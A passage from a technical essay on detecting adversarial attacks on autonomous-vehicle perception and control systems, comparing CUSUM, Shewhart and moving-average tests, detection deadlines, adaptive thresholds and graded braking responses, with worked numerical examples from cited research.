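Take the Gaussian score from before, whose mean the attack raises by *μ*. The log-likelihood ratio of a frame with score *x* is *μx* − *μ*²/2. Under attack it averages *D* = *μ*²/2, and its variance is *μ*², or 2*D*. If frames are independent, means and variances both add up. Starting from zero, the evidence after *m* attacked frames is therefore Gaussian with mean *mD* and variance 2*mD*, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold *b* is

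$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{mD - b}{\sqrt{2mD}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *z*.

With *D* = 2 (a shift of two standard deviations), the total over five frames averages 10, with a variance of 20 (a standard deviation of 4.5). The threshold of 18.5 is 1.9 standard deviations above that average, so the total exceeds it in about 3% of five-frame attacks. The table repeats the calculation for longer attacks and for a threshold of 11.6, which allows one false alarm per hour.

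| Evidence supplied, *mD* | Frames at *D* = 2 | Frames at *D* = 0.5 | Detected, one false alarm per 1,000 hours | Detected, one false alarm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 3% | 36% |
| 12 | 6 | 24 | 9% | 53% |
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 59% | 91% |
| 30 | 15 | 60 | 93% | 99% |

These figures are slightly too low because they are based only on the total at the last attacked frame. CUSUM can cross the threshold earlier and fall back, and its reset at zero discards some low-scoring frames at the start. Together these effects add a few percentage points at most.

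Length and strength enter the formula only as the product *mD*, so an attacker can trade one for the other. Five frames at *D* = 2 are exactly as hard to detect as 20 frames at *D* = 0.5.

False alarms can no longer be reduced without missing many more attacks. Lowering the false alarm rate from one per hour to one per 1,000 hours cuts the detection of five-frame attacks from 36% to 3%. Raising it to one per minute would increase detection to 71%, but drivers would not tolerate that many false alarms.

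The attacker can also try again after a fraction of a second, because each normal frame after the attack lowers the total by 2 on average, as fast as the attacked frames raised it. Ten five-frame bursts, spaced far enough apart for the total to return to zero, would have only about a one-in-four chance of triggering an alarm.

### Too late for the attack, or too late for the vehicle

An alarm can come after the attack has ended, or after the detection deadline, the latest moment at which the vehicle can still respond safely. Much of the literature treats these two limits alike. Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2012), in *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes*, count any alarm after the signal disappears as a miss. *Infinite Factorial Linear Dynamical Systems for Transient Signal Detection* (2025) sets the tolerable delay equal to the signal's duration, so the two limits coincide.

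Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues (2022) distinguish two scenarios in *Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection*. In the first, the phenomenon itself is short. In the second, a fault or attack may last much longer, but the system becomes unsafe unless the alarm comes within a "required time-to-alert". Nikiforov (2024), in *Reliable detection of transient change*, notes that an alarm after the end of a short phenomenon is sometimes acceptable. The time-to-alert is stricter because, according to *Detection and Detectability of Changes in a Multi-parameter Exponential Distribution*, only an alarm within that time lets the system reconfigure itself without compromising safety.

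The car at 100 km/h had a time budget of 17 frames. Suppose an attacker projects a phantom obstacle for six frames, just enough for a tracker with the 0.2-second confirmation rule to accept it. The tracker may then keep the phantom for another 60 frames. An alarm at frame 12 comes six frames after the attack has ended, but still gives the car time to discard the phantom before it has to brake. Now suppose a patch hides a real obstacle for three seconds and the alarm comes at frame 20. The attack is still going on, but the car can no longer stop short of the obstacle, and braking would only make the impact less severe.

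CUSUM rarely produces a useful late alarm, because its total tends to fall once the attack stops. If the total is 10 at that point, the chance that normal frames will push it up to 18.5 before it returns to zero is at most e^−8.5, or about 1 in 5,000. A detector could re-examine recorded frames instead. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) describes a test for a change that has started and ended, which uses the highest value that the CUSUM total reached anywhere in the record. Because the record has a fixed length, the threshold can be lower. For a ten-second clip of 300 frames, a threshold of ln(300/0.01), or 10.3, limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, and a five-frame attack at *D* = 2 reaches it about 47% of the time.

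Checking every clip this way would produce far too many false alarms, so something else has to select the clips, such as hard braking for which the vehicle detected no cause. The result could still help a manufacturer warn other cars about a doctored road sign, even if it came too late for the first car.

### Maximising the chance of an alarm in time

If an alarm after frame *L* has no value, average delay is the wrong thing to minimise. Suppose *L* is 17. A detector that catches half of all attacks at frame 5 and the rest at frame 45 has an average delay of 25 frames, but it still catches half of them in time, while a detector that always takes 20 frames catches none in time. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) argues more generally that the probability of detection within a given interval should replace average delay.

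The theory of transient change detection does this in a worst-case form. Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2017), in *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile of Finite Duration*, minimise the probability of a miss while limiting the probability of a false alarm:

$$\min_T \; \sup_{\nu} P_\nu(T - \nu + 1 > L \mid T \ge \nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{\ell} P_\infty(\ell \le T < \ell + N) \le \alpha$$

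Here *T* is the frame of the alarm and *ν* the first attacked frame. The first expression is the probability that the alarm comes more than *L* frames into the attack, for the least favourable starting frame and given no earlier false alarm. The second is the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of *N* normal frames. Alarms on frame 1 and frame *L* count equally, and an alarm on frame *L* + 1 counts as a miss. (Huang and Veeravalli's latency reverses the problem by fixing the probability of a miss and minimising the window.)

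Guépié and colleagues started from a version of CUSUM that sums the evidence over the last 1, 2, and so on up to *L* frames and compares each sum with its own threshold. When they optimised the thresholds, only the longest sum mattered. The result is the finite moving average test, which raises an alarm when the sum of the log-likelihood ratios over the last *L* frames exceeds a fixed threshold. This test is the best in a restricted class, but in 2022 Egea-Roca and colleagues still described the general question of optimality as open.

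They also give an upper bound on its probability of a miss for Gaussian scores, which in the notation used here is

$$P_{\text{miss}} \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\big((1-\alpha)^{1/N}\big) - \sqrt{2DL}\right)$$

The first term depends only on the allowed false-alarm rate and is 5.6 for about one false alarm per 1,000 hours. With *D* = 2 and a window that matches the attack's length, the test detects at least 12% of five-frame attacks, 76% of ten-frame attacks and 98% of fifteen-frame attacks. In the table, CUSUM detected 3%, 59% and 93%. Some of this gap comes from CUSUM's cautious threshold of 18.5. Lowering it to about 17 would raise CUSUM's figures to about 6%, 68% and 95% and still keep to one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

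The moving average test also depends on the right window length. A test with a 15-frame window detects only about one in a thousand five-frame attacks by the time they end, because ten normal frames dilute the five attacked ones. A designer who doesn't know how long attacks will last could run windows of 5, 10 and 15 frames in parallel and give each a third of the permitted false alarms. That would detect about 9%, 70% and 97% of attacks of the matching lengths, which is hardly better than CUSUM with the lower threshold. So a cleverer rule gains little here, and five-frame attacks go undetected mainly because they provide too little evidence.

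Satellite navigation already has requirements of this kind. Egea-Roca and colleagues apply their tests to aircraft receivers, which must raise an alarm within six one-second samples of a fault, a limit called the time-to-alert. The permitted probability is 8 in 10,000 for a miss and 2 in 100,000 for a false alarm over a 150-second approach. The moving average test meets these limits for faults of at least 3.4 standard deviations, while a simpler test that judges separate blocks of samples meets them only for faults of at least 4.7. The best block length is about half the time-to-alert, because a fault can begin in the middle of one block and the detector then needs time to complete another.

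The same miss probability is hard to achieve in a car. With one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the required shift under the moving average formula is about 1.3 for the 47-frame budget at 50 km/h, 2.1 for the 17-frame budget at 100 km/h and 3.9 for a five-frame window, provided the attack lasts for the whole window.

### Judging a single frame

In the extreme case, only an alarm on the first attacked frame counts. All earlier frames are normal and contain no evidence about the attack, so combining them with the current frame can only make detection worse. The best rule is the Shewhart test, the single-frame detector that did poorly against persistent attacks. It raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio of the current frame alone exceeds a threshold.

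Pollak and Krieger, in *Shewhart Revisited*, proved that for a given mean time to false alarm, no test is more likely than the Shewhart test to detect a change the moment it occurs. They found it remarkable that it beats CUSUM on this criterion even for changes of moderate size. Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, proved that the Shewhart test is also optimal under a version of Lorden's worst-case criterion.

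In the running example, if CUSUM starts from zero, the first attacked frame must supply all 18.5 units of evidence, which takes a score of 10.25. The Shewhart test requires a score of only 5.6. Even this optimal test detects the first attacked frame in about 1 in 7,000 attacks when the shift is 2, and the shift must be 5.6 for it to detect it in half of them.

Moustakides also worked out when the two tests coincide. For a Gaussian score whose mean shifts by *μ*, CUSUM reduces to the Shewhart test if the mean time to false alarm is at most 1/Φ(−*μ*/2) frames. A shift of 6.18 allows a mean time of 1,000 frames, and the worst-case average delay is then 1.001 frames. But at 30 frames per second, 1,000 frames are only 33 seconds of driving. For one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the shift would have to exceed 11, so a single frame is enough only against attacks that change the score by a very large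 amount.

Moustakides shows that if the distributions vary from frame to frame, as they would when a car drives into fog, the detector's threshold should vary too, so that the probability of detection is the same at every frame. Pollak and Krieger show that if the detector monitors several scores, running a separate Shewhart test on each is not optimal.

Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, extend the theory from one frame to a window of any length. For a two-frame window, their statistic is

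$$W_t = \ell_t + \ell_t\,\ell_{t-1}$$

where *ℓ*ₜ is the likelihood ratio of frame *t*. The first term covers an attack that began in the current frame and the second an attack that began one frame earlier. The sum leaves out earlier starts, since an alarm for those would already be too late. A longer window adds one product for each extra frame.

In the optimal rule, the alarm threshold depends on the most recent likelihood ratios. Strong evidence from one frame still counts in the next, so waiting can be better than raising the alarm immediately. Tajer and Heydari prove that this rule exactly maximises the probability of success averaged over possible starting frames. For the worst starting frame, they prove optimality only in the limit of long windows and rare false alarms.

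The simulations compared the tests for a shift of 1. A test succeeded if it raised an alarm on the first or second attacked frame, and its reported success rate was the worst of five starting points. With a mean time to false alarm of about 20 frames, the new rule succeeded in 45.5% of cases, the Shewhart test in 45.2% and CUSUM in 43.2%. At about 100 frames, the figures were 19.2%, 17.6% and 9.9%, so CUSUM's success rate fell the most as false alarms became rarer. Even at 100 frames, there would be a false alarm every three seconds, which is too often for any vehicle.

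Tajer and Heydari also show that ln(*γ*)/*D*, where *γ* is the mean time to false alarm in frames, marks a boundary for the window length. As false alarms become rarer, the probability of success approaches 1 if the window is longer than this boundary by any fixed percentage, but may approach zero if the window is short and fixed. With *D* = 2 and one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the boundary is about nine frames.

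In another example, the change narrows the spread of the observations instead of shifting their mean, and the likelihood ratio of a single observation can never exceed 5. At strict false alarm rates, CUSUM starting from zero can't reach its threshold within two frames, whatever the data. A designer can create the same problem by giving CUSUM only a "suspicious" or "normal" label for each frame. If the attack shifts the mean by 2 and the cut-off is halfway between the two means, a "suspicious" label is 5.3 times as probable under attack as in normal driving, so it adds 1.67 to the total. Starting from zero, CUSUM needs at least 12 such labels to reach the threshold of 18.5, so it can't detect a ten-frame attack before it ends, however obvious the attack is.

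### Attacks that stay faint

An attacker who can't finish quickly can instead use a weaker attack that is harder to detect. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) studied how much damage such an attacker can do against any possible detector. In their model, a controller operates a linear system and uses a Kalman filter to predict each measurement. The attacker knows the system and replaces the controller's commands.

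An attack is called *ε*-stealthy if no detector that reliably catches it can have a false-alarm probability that falls faster than e^−*εk* as the number of observations *k* grows. This requires *D*, the long-run evidence per observation, to be at most *ε*, so the typical delay at one false alarm per 1,000 hours is at least about 18.5/*ε* frames.

Bai and colleagues measure damage as the increase in the mean squared error of the predictions, in units of the normal variance of the prediction error. For a single measured quantity, the increase can't exceed *δ* − 1, where *δ* is the solution of

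$$\delta = 2\varepsilon + 1 + \ln\delta, \qquad \delta \ge 1$$

An attack with *ε* = 0.5 can add at most about 2.1 in these units and takes about 37 frames to detect. With *ε* = 0.01, the limit falls to 0.21, but detection takes about 1,850 frames, or about a minute. At *ε* = 0, the attack is undetectable and does no damage. For small *ε*, the limit is roughly 2√*ε*, so halving the damage cuts the evidence to a quarter, and fainter attacks do more damage per unit of evidence. In some systems, an attacker can reach the limit exactly by making the prediction errors look like ordinary noise with a larger variance. This requires no live information except the controller's normal command.

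The bound doesn't transfer directly to a car's cameras, because it covers linear systems and attacks on actuators. It also averages both damage and evidence over an unlimited time, so any attack that ends adds zero to both averages. The bound therefore describes slow, persistent manipulation and can't rule out a crash caused by a few bad frames.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold, and always keeps the test statistic just below that threshold. This attacker adapts if the designer lowers the threshold, so the usual measure of a detector, the share of attacks it catches, is zero for every detector. Urbina and colleagues instead plot the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms.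 The better detector permits less deviation at the same false alarm rate.

The same reasoning applies to the running example if the attacker can set each score exactly. Under a single-frame test, the attacker can keep every score as high as 5.6 indefinitely. CUSUM tuned to a shift of 2 adds 2*x* − 2 to a running sum for each frame with score *x*. The attacker must keep that sum below 18.5, so the scores over *n* frames can total at most 9.25 + *n*.

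| Attack length | Largest total score, single-frame test | Largest total score, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| 2 frames | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| 5 frames | 28 | 14 |
| 17 frames | 96 | 26 |

CUSUM is the laxer test for a single frame but much stricter for anything longer than two frames. A designer could run both tests and impose both limits, but would need slightly higher thresholds to keep the overall false alarm rate the same.

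Urbina and colleagues found a similar advantage for CUSUM on a water-treatment testbed. In 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average, their attacker made the reported water level in a tank rise more slowly than the real one. The tank overflowed when the two levels differed by 0.3 m. When the detector tested each measurement separately, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented a spill.

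The quality of the prediction mattered too. In another stage of the plant, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the equipment. None of the three process models used in the detector could stop the attacker permanently, but with the best one, doing this undetected took more than five minutes, compared with less than three with the other two.

A car can crash within seconds, so damage per unit of time is a poor measure of an attack on it. Urbina and colleagues advise designers to define the worst undetected attack for their own system. For a driving system, this could be measured by how many frames an undetected attacker can hide an obstacle for, or how far the attacker can displace it, before the detection deadline.

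### Whether a weak attack can do harm

Urbina and colleagues also give the main reply to the argument against waiting. An attacker who must stay undetected has to imitate normal behaviour, and the closer the imitation, the smaller the damage. A brief attack that deviates only slightly from normal behaviour may therefore not change what the vehicle does.

How well this reply works depends on the tracker. If the tracker deletes a track only after 60 missed frames, an attacker who wants to hide a car it is already tracking has to keep up the attack for all 60. CUSUM with a threshold of 18.5 will then detect the attack 99% of the time if the attack supplies about 39 units of evidence in total. That is 0.65 units per frame, which corresponds to a shift of only 1.1. Under the nighttime tracker's half-second rule, the attack needs only 15 frames, so it has to supply 2.6 units per frame for CUSUM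 to detect it as reliably.

The reply is weaker for a creation attack. Six frames can be enough to confirm a phantom, and CUSUM needs 6.5 per frame, a shift of 3.6, to detect 99% of such attacks before they end. The reply is weakest for the commercial systems that memorise traffic signs, where one false detection may be enough and even the Shewhart test would need a shift of about 8. A stricter confirmation rule would force the attacker to supply more evidence but would also delay the response to real obstacles.

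An attack can also be faint in the detector's score and still be strong enough to fool the perception software. In the model of Bai and colleagues, the same prediction error determines both the damage and the evidence, so one can't grow without the other. This isn't guaranteed in a driving system. If the score measures the mismatch between an object's predicted and detected positions, an attacker can't make a tracked car jump several metres without producing a high score. But a phantom that appears where there was no track contradicts no prediction, and a patch that stops a network from recognising a new obstacle may leave this score unchanged.

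## The case for letting the time to collision set the alarm threshold

CUSUM's average delay of 37 frames for an attack with *D* = 0.5 fits the time budget at 50 km/h but not the 17-frame budget at 100 km/h. On an empty motorway, the same detector could take several seconds longer without risk. Any single threshold will be too slow near a hazard or cause needless false alarms everywhere else. A single window length has the same problem. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) warns that a test with a long window reacts slowly and will miss some attacks that do immediate harm.

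An adaptive detector changes its threshold or window with the time available, so that it gathers more evidence on a clear road and decides faster when a hazard is close. Automatic emergency braking already works on this principle. The version simulated in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) warns the driver when the time to collision becomes too short to react and stop, then brakes in phases as that time falls further.

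### Computing a detection deadline

The simplest deadline depends only on braking. *Dual Stress* (2026), which concerns collision warnings for automated navigation, divides the braking needed to avoid contact by the vehicle's maximum braking. The deadline is the last moment before this ratio passes 1, and an alarm counts as actionable only if it comes at least 0.1 s earlier. For the car at 100 km/h, subtracting the latency from this deadline gives the same 17 frames as the time budget.

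This assumes that the car holds its speed, which it may not do under attack. Akowuah and Kong (2021), in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of an attacker who makes a speed sensor read too low, so that the cruise control accelerates towards the car in front. Reachability analysis allows for this by working out every state that the vehicle could get into, whatever commands the false readings provoke. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, do it in four steps:

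1. Start from the latest estimate of the vehicle's state (its position and speed, say) that has already left the detection window without an alarm. Newer estimates may still turn out to be false.
2. Predict the next state with a linear model, *x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ + *v*ₜ, where *u* is the command to the actuators and *v* a disturbance. Allow every command that the actuators can carry out and every disturbance up to a fixed size.
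3. Enclose all the resulting states in a box. Its upper edge in each dimension is the prediction for mid-range commands, plus the most that other commands could add, plus the most that disturbances could add. The box is larger than the true set of reachable states, so any error is on the safe side.
4. Repeat until the box touches the unsafe set, the states that the vehicle must avoid. If that first happens at step *t* + 1, the deadline is *t* steps.

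The count starts from an old estimate because an attack could have begun immediately after it.

Suppose the car is again travelling at 100 km/h, with a stationary obstacle 80 m ahead, but false readings could make it accelerate at 3 m/s² until the brakes engage. The deadline then falls from 17 frames to 9, because the car covers more ground before braking and needs more room to stop.

The choice of unsafe set matters even more. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a distance to the obstacle below zero, for which the same calculation gives a deadline of 76 frames, the moment of impact. For a car, the unsafe set has to include every state from which full braking can no longer prevent a collision. Xu, Chen and colleagues, in *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, criticise the earlier method on this point and base the alarm threshold on whether a recovery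 controller could still return the system to safety.

### Adjusting the window

Zhang and colleagues' detector averages the mismatch between predicted and measured states over a window and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a fixed threshold. It sets the window length equal to the deadline, up to a maximum. A shorter window contains fewer normal readings from before the attack, so the average rises faster, but random noise cancels out less.

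If the window shrinks from 30 steps to 10, for example, the readings from 11 to 30 steps ago drop out before the detector has finished checking them. The detector therefore goes back and tests them with the shorter window.

Zhang and colleagues simulated five systems, including a turning vehicle and a quadrotor, under attacks that falsified, delayed or replayed sensor readings. They ran each of the 15 combinations of system and attack 100 times with the adaptive window and with a fixed one. The table shows the vehicle results and the totals.

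| Case | Too many false alarms: adaptive | Too many false alarms: fixed | Missed deadline: adaptive | Missed deadline: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, falsified readings | 71 | 5 | 0 | 34 |
| Vehicle, delayed readings | 13 | 0 | 76 | 100 |
| Vehicle, replayed readings | 40 | 3 | 10 | 36 |
| All 15 cases (1,500 runs) | 478 | 224 | 96 | 1,132 |

The adaptive window cut missed deadlines from 75% of runs to 6%, while the share of runs with too many false alarms rose from 15% to 32%. The standard for "too many" is lenient. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues counted a run as having too many only if its false positive rate exceeded 10%. At the vehicle simulation's 50 steps per second, a detector could raise almost five false alarms a second and stay within such a limit.

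The detector missed 76 deadlines when readings were delayed, so matching the window to the deadline doesn't guarantee an alarm before the deadline. Zhang and colleagues attribute such misses to attacks that barely affect the system. If they are right, the misses may be harmless, but the detector still needs enough evidence to cross its threshold, however short its window.

Another test used a small model car driving at 4 m/s, with 20 speed readings per second. With 2.5 m/s added to the readings, the adaptive detector raised the alarm at the first step. A detector with a fixed window of 30 steps raised it only after the car had left its safe speed range.

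### Adjusting the evidence

Akowuah and Kong use CUSUM instead of a window. Like the nonparametric CUSUM described earlier, their detector adds up the size of each prediction error minus an allowance. It adapts the allowance and keeps the threshold fixed. A smaller allowance makes the total climb faster, both during attacks and in normal driving.

The method estimates the deadline without a model of the vehicle. It finds the fastest rise and fall of each sensor's reading in recorded driving, assumes that the current reading could keep changing at that rate, and computes when it would first enter an unsafe range. A table prepared in advance then gives the allowance that meets the deadline. The recording was about two and a half hours of trips in one car, so it may well contain nothing as abrupt as an emergency stop.

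Such a table has a problem because the delay depends on the attack as well as the allowance. The delays below are for four of the simulated attacks that Akowuah and Kong inserted into the recorded data.

| Attack | Allowance 0.2 | Allowance 0.5 | Allowance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount added to the reading | 0.30 s | 0.53 s | 1.40 s |
| Reading changed gradually | 1.57 s | 2.09 s | 2.56 s |
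| Reading delayed by 10 s | 2.21 s | 2.48 s | 2.76 s |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0.42 s | 2.24 s | 4.63 s |

For a deadline of one second, an allowance of 0.5 is low enough if the attacker adds a fixed amount, but not if the attacker replays old readings. None of these settings is low enough for the other two attacks. The detector can't identify the type of attack, so a cautious designer has to use the row with the longest detection delay.

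Akowuah and Kong also compared their detector with a fixed time window, using a deadline 5 s after the attack began. Their detector met the deadline for all six attacks, and the fixed window missed it every time. However, the longest delay in their results is 4.63 s, so CUSUM would have met this deadline at any allowance from 0.2 to 0.8 without adapting. The experiment is therefore better evidence that CUSUM beats a slow window than that adaptation helps.

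*Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS* (Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong, 2023) presents a later version with a variable window and has a similar limitation. In its experiment, the attack began at 10 s and the deadline was 16 s. The fixed-window detector always raised the alarm at 17.5 s, while the variable-window detector met the deadline with suitable settings. A shorter fixed window might have done as well on this one deadline. Adaptation should show a benefit when deadlines vary and both detectors have the same overall false alarm rate, but neither experiment tests that.

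### An attacker who chooses the moment

An attacker who knows when the detector is patient can plan around it. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, treat this as a game. The defender first sets a threshold for each of *T* time steps. The attacker, who knows all of them, then chooses when to start and continues until detected. The defender's loss is

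$$L = cN + C\sum_{k=1}^{T} F_k + \sum_{k=s}^{e} H_k$$

where *N* is the number of times the threshold changes and *c* the cost of each change, *F*ₖ is the false alarm rate at step *k* and *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *H*ₖ is the damage an attack does at step *k*. The attack starts at *s*, and the detector catches it at *e*. The attacker maximises the last sum, and the defender picks the thresholds that minimise the total loss given the attacker's best reply.

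To solve the game, Ghafouri and colleagues fix a cap on the damage and work backwards from the last time step to find the thresholds that keep the damage from every possible attack below that cap with the least loss. They repeat this for every possible cap and choose the one with the lowest total loss.

Their example is a water network over one day, in which damage is proportional to hourly demand. With *C* = 8, the best fixed threshold has a detection delay of 6 hours. The attacker starts at hour 9 and does 99 units of damage, and the total loss is 181.86. With adaptive thresholds and a penalty of 10 per change, the delay is 23 hours until hour 11, 1 hour from hour 12 to hour 15, when demand is high, and 3 hours from hour 17 on. The attacker then does best by starting at hour 13, which causes 39 units of damage, and the total loss falls to 138.88.

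Subtracting the damage from each total leaves 83 units for false alarms and threshold changes with the fixed threshold and 100 with the adaptive ones. The adaptive thresholds therefore did better only because they reduced the damage. They lost this advantage once the penalty for each change reached 45 units, but in a car, changing the threshold only means changing a number in software.

Using a high threshold in quiet periods also does less harm than one might expect. In the model, the detector catches an attack that began under a high threshold as soon as the threshold falls far enough. CUSUM behaves the same way. If an attack has already raised the total to 10 when a hazard comes into view, lowering the threshold to 8.5 triggers the alarm at once.

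The game is an optimistic model of driving in other respects. Its attackers never stop early, so it leaves out the short bursts on which CUSUM performs worst. It also assumes a fixed delay at each threshold, although real delays vary. Most importantly, both players know the damage schedule, and the attacker can't alter it. A water company knows roughly when demand will peak, but a car has to use its sensors to determine when it is in danger. *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) drops the fixed schedule and uses reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error, to adapt the threshold to an attacker who may push the system past its safety boundary at any time.

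### What a 17-frame deadline costs

To meet the 17-frame budget on average against an attack with *D* = 0.5, the adaptive detector has to lower its threshold to 17 × 0.5 = 8.5. By the delay formula, that means a false alarm about every 2.7 minutes while the threshold is in force. (The finer approximation used earlier gives about 17 minutes.)

This threshold would be useless as a permanent setting, but it applies only near a hazard, and a single spell of 17 frames has about a 1 in 290 chance of a false alarm. If these spells together may cause one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the car can have one such spell every three and a half hours, or one every half hour by the finer approximation. That might be enough on a quiet motorway, but in city traffic a car comes close to hazards far more often.

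Detection takes 17 frames on average, but many attacks take longer. After 17 attacked frames, the evidence has a mean of 8.5, which equals the threshold, and a standard deviation of 4.1, so nearly half of all attacks would still be undetected at the deadline.

The moving average test, which sums the evidence over a window of fixed length, shows roughly how much more frequent false alarms become when the test has to catch a larger share of attacks by the deadline. With a 17-frame window, the average time between false alarms varies with that share as follows.

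| Evidence per frame, *D* | Half of attacks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 15 seconds | 1 second |
| 1 | 3,400 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| 2 | practically never | practically never | 5,700 hours |

(These intervals are slightly too short, because neighbouring windows share most of their frames and false alarms tend to come in clusters.)

For weak attacks, lowering the threshold can't make the detector reliable within 17 frames at any tolerable false alarm rate. For strong attacks, the ordinary threshold, which gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours, is already low enough. Adapting the threshold makes the most difference for attacks of intermediate strength, around *D* = 1, where a false alarm every few hours may be acceptable if it can happen only near a hazard.

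Das and Ganguly (2026), in *OT-DETECT*, derive a limit of this kind for CUSUM without assuming Gaussian scores. The probability that the alarm comes *d* or more samples after the start of the attack is at most

$$e^{\theta h - c d}$$

where *h* is the threshold, and *θ* and *c* are positive constants that depend on how strongly the attack shifts the score. In the running example with *D* = 0.5, *h* = 8.5 and *d* = 17, even the best choice of constants gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing. With *D* = 2, the bound is 0.8%.

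Das and Ganguly also bound the probability of a false alarm over a limited period, which sets a minimum for *h*, while the deadline sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, their theory can't guarantee both the false-alarm bound and detection by the deadline, and the designer needs a longer deadline or a better score.

### When the deadline comes from attacked perception

A more basic objection is that an adaptive detector requires an estimate of how close the hazard is. In the model-car experiment, the unsafe set was a range of speeds fixed in advance. On a road, it depends on where the other road users are, and the vehicle estimates their positions from the same perception data that the attacker may have corrupted.

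Suppose a patch hides the stalled car 80 m ahead, and perception reports 200 m of free road. At 100 km/h, the detector computes a deadline of 147 frames, but the true deadline is 17. Because the computed deadline is so long, the detector keeps its threshold at 18.5. With *D* = 0.5, the alarm comes at frame 37 on average. Even if the car then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the stalled car at about 57 km/h.

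A creation attack can shorten the deadline by placing a phantom close ahead, but the alarm is then meant to stop the car from braking for something that isn't there. A false alarm could lead the car to ignore a real obstacle, and lowering the threshold as the deadline shortens makes this mistake more likely the closer the obstacle is. A designer would need a separate, stricter threshold for dismissing an obstacle. The case for an adaptive threshold is stronger when the attacker corrupts some other sensor, such as the speed sensor in Akowuah and Kong's example, and the car can still detect the hazard.

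The detectors' designers acknowledge some of these limits. Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong exclude attacks on a vehicle's computer vision and note that their detector may sometimes use a wrong deadline. Akowuah and Kong assume that the attacker knows nothing about the detector. Xu and colleagues criticize Zhang and colleagues' method for relying on past sensor data, because a stealthy attack may have corrupted readings that passed the test.

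One reply is to compute the deadline from an independent range sensor as well. If the detector monitors the camera, a radar or lidar can measure the distance to whatever is ahead, and the detector can use the shorter of the camera's deadline and the range sensor's. A patch that fools the camera then no longer hides how close the collision is. A spurious radar echo would only lower the alarm threshold for a moment, which is much less disruptive than braking for the echo. The drawbacks are the extra hardware and the risk that an attacker deceives both sensors. The attack detector also becomes less important, because if the radar is good enough to show that a collision is close, the emergency brake can use it directly.

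The vehicle could also use a map to lower the threshold before junctions, pedestrian crossings and sharp bends, regardless of the camera's output, much as the water company lowers its threshold at midday. A patch on a car can't alter the map. But the map doesn't show the stalled car either, and the vehicle has to know its own position, which an attacker may falsify with fake GPS signals. In a city with a crossing every hundred metres, the threshold would be low most of the time.

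The most cautious response is to plan for the worst state the attacker could be hiding. Xu and colleagues estimate a range that should contain the true state and set the highest threshold at which recovery is still possible from anywhere in it. To find that range, they assume the attacker corrupts as few sensors as possible. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) deals with attacks that leave several states equally plausible. In *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*, Ghafouri and Koutsoukos (2016) designed an intersection controller that prevents collisions and deadlock even under attacks its detector can't detect.

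Planning for the worst case limits a car's speed when there may be obstacles it can't see. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proves a worst-case result for a car following another. The car still has room to brake if the gap at the start of the attack covers the headway time (the time allowed for reacting) plus the braking distance, and if detection finishes within the headway time. The proof assumes that the car's average speed during detection is no higher than its speed at the start.

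The same reasoning applies to the hidden stalled car if the approaching car brakes fully at every alarm. CUSUM with a threshold of 18.5 needs about 75 frames, or 2.5 s, to catch 99% of attacks with *D* = 0.5. With 80 m of visibility and 0.3 s of latency, the approaching car must drive no faster than 69 km/h to allow for that delay. At that speed, it can keep the same threshold without determining whether an obstacle is there.

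## The case for responding before the detector is sure

Most of the designs so far leave the car's driving unchanged until the alarm, even when the evidence has reached 15 against a threshold of 18.5 and there is good reason to suspect an attack. With a graded response, weaker evidence triggers a mild, reversible measure, such as light braking or a larger gap, and only the alarm triggers an emergency stop. This gives the detector more time to reach the alarm threshold, which can stay high to keep needless emergency stops rare.

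### What a second of light braking is worth

The car in the earlier example is travelling at 100 km/h, with a stationary obstacle 80 m ahead and 0.3 s of latency. If the detector takes another second to reach a decision and the car holds its speed until it brakes, it covers 8.3 m during the latency and 27.8 m during that second. That leaves 43.9 m for braking, but a full stop at 7 m/s² takes 55.1 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h.

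If the car brakes at 3 m/s² during that second, it covers 26.3 m, only 1.5 m less than it would at a constant 100 km/h. But it then starts full braking at 89 km/h and needs 43.9 m to stop, so it comes to rest about 1.5 m short of the obstacle.

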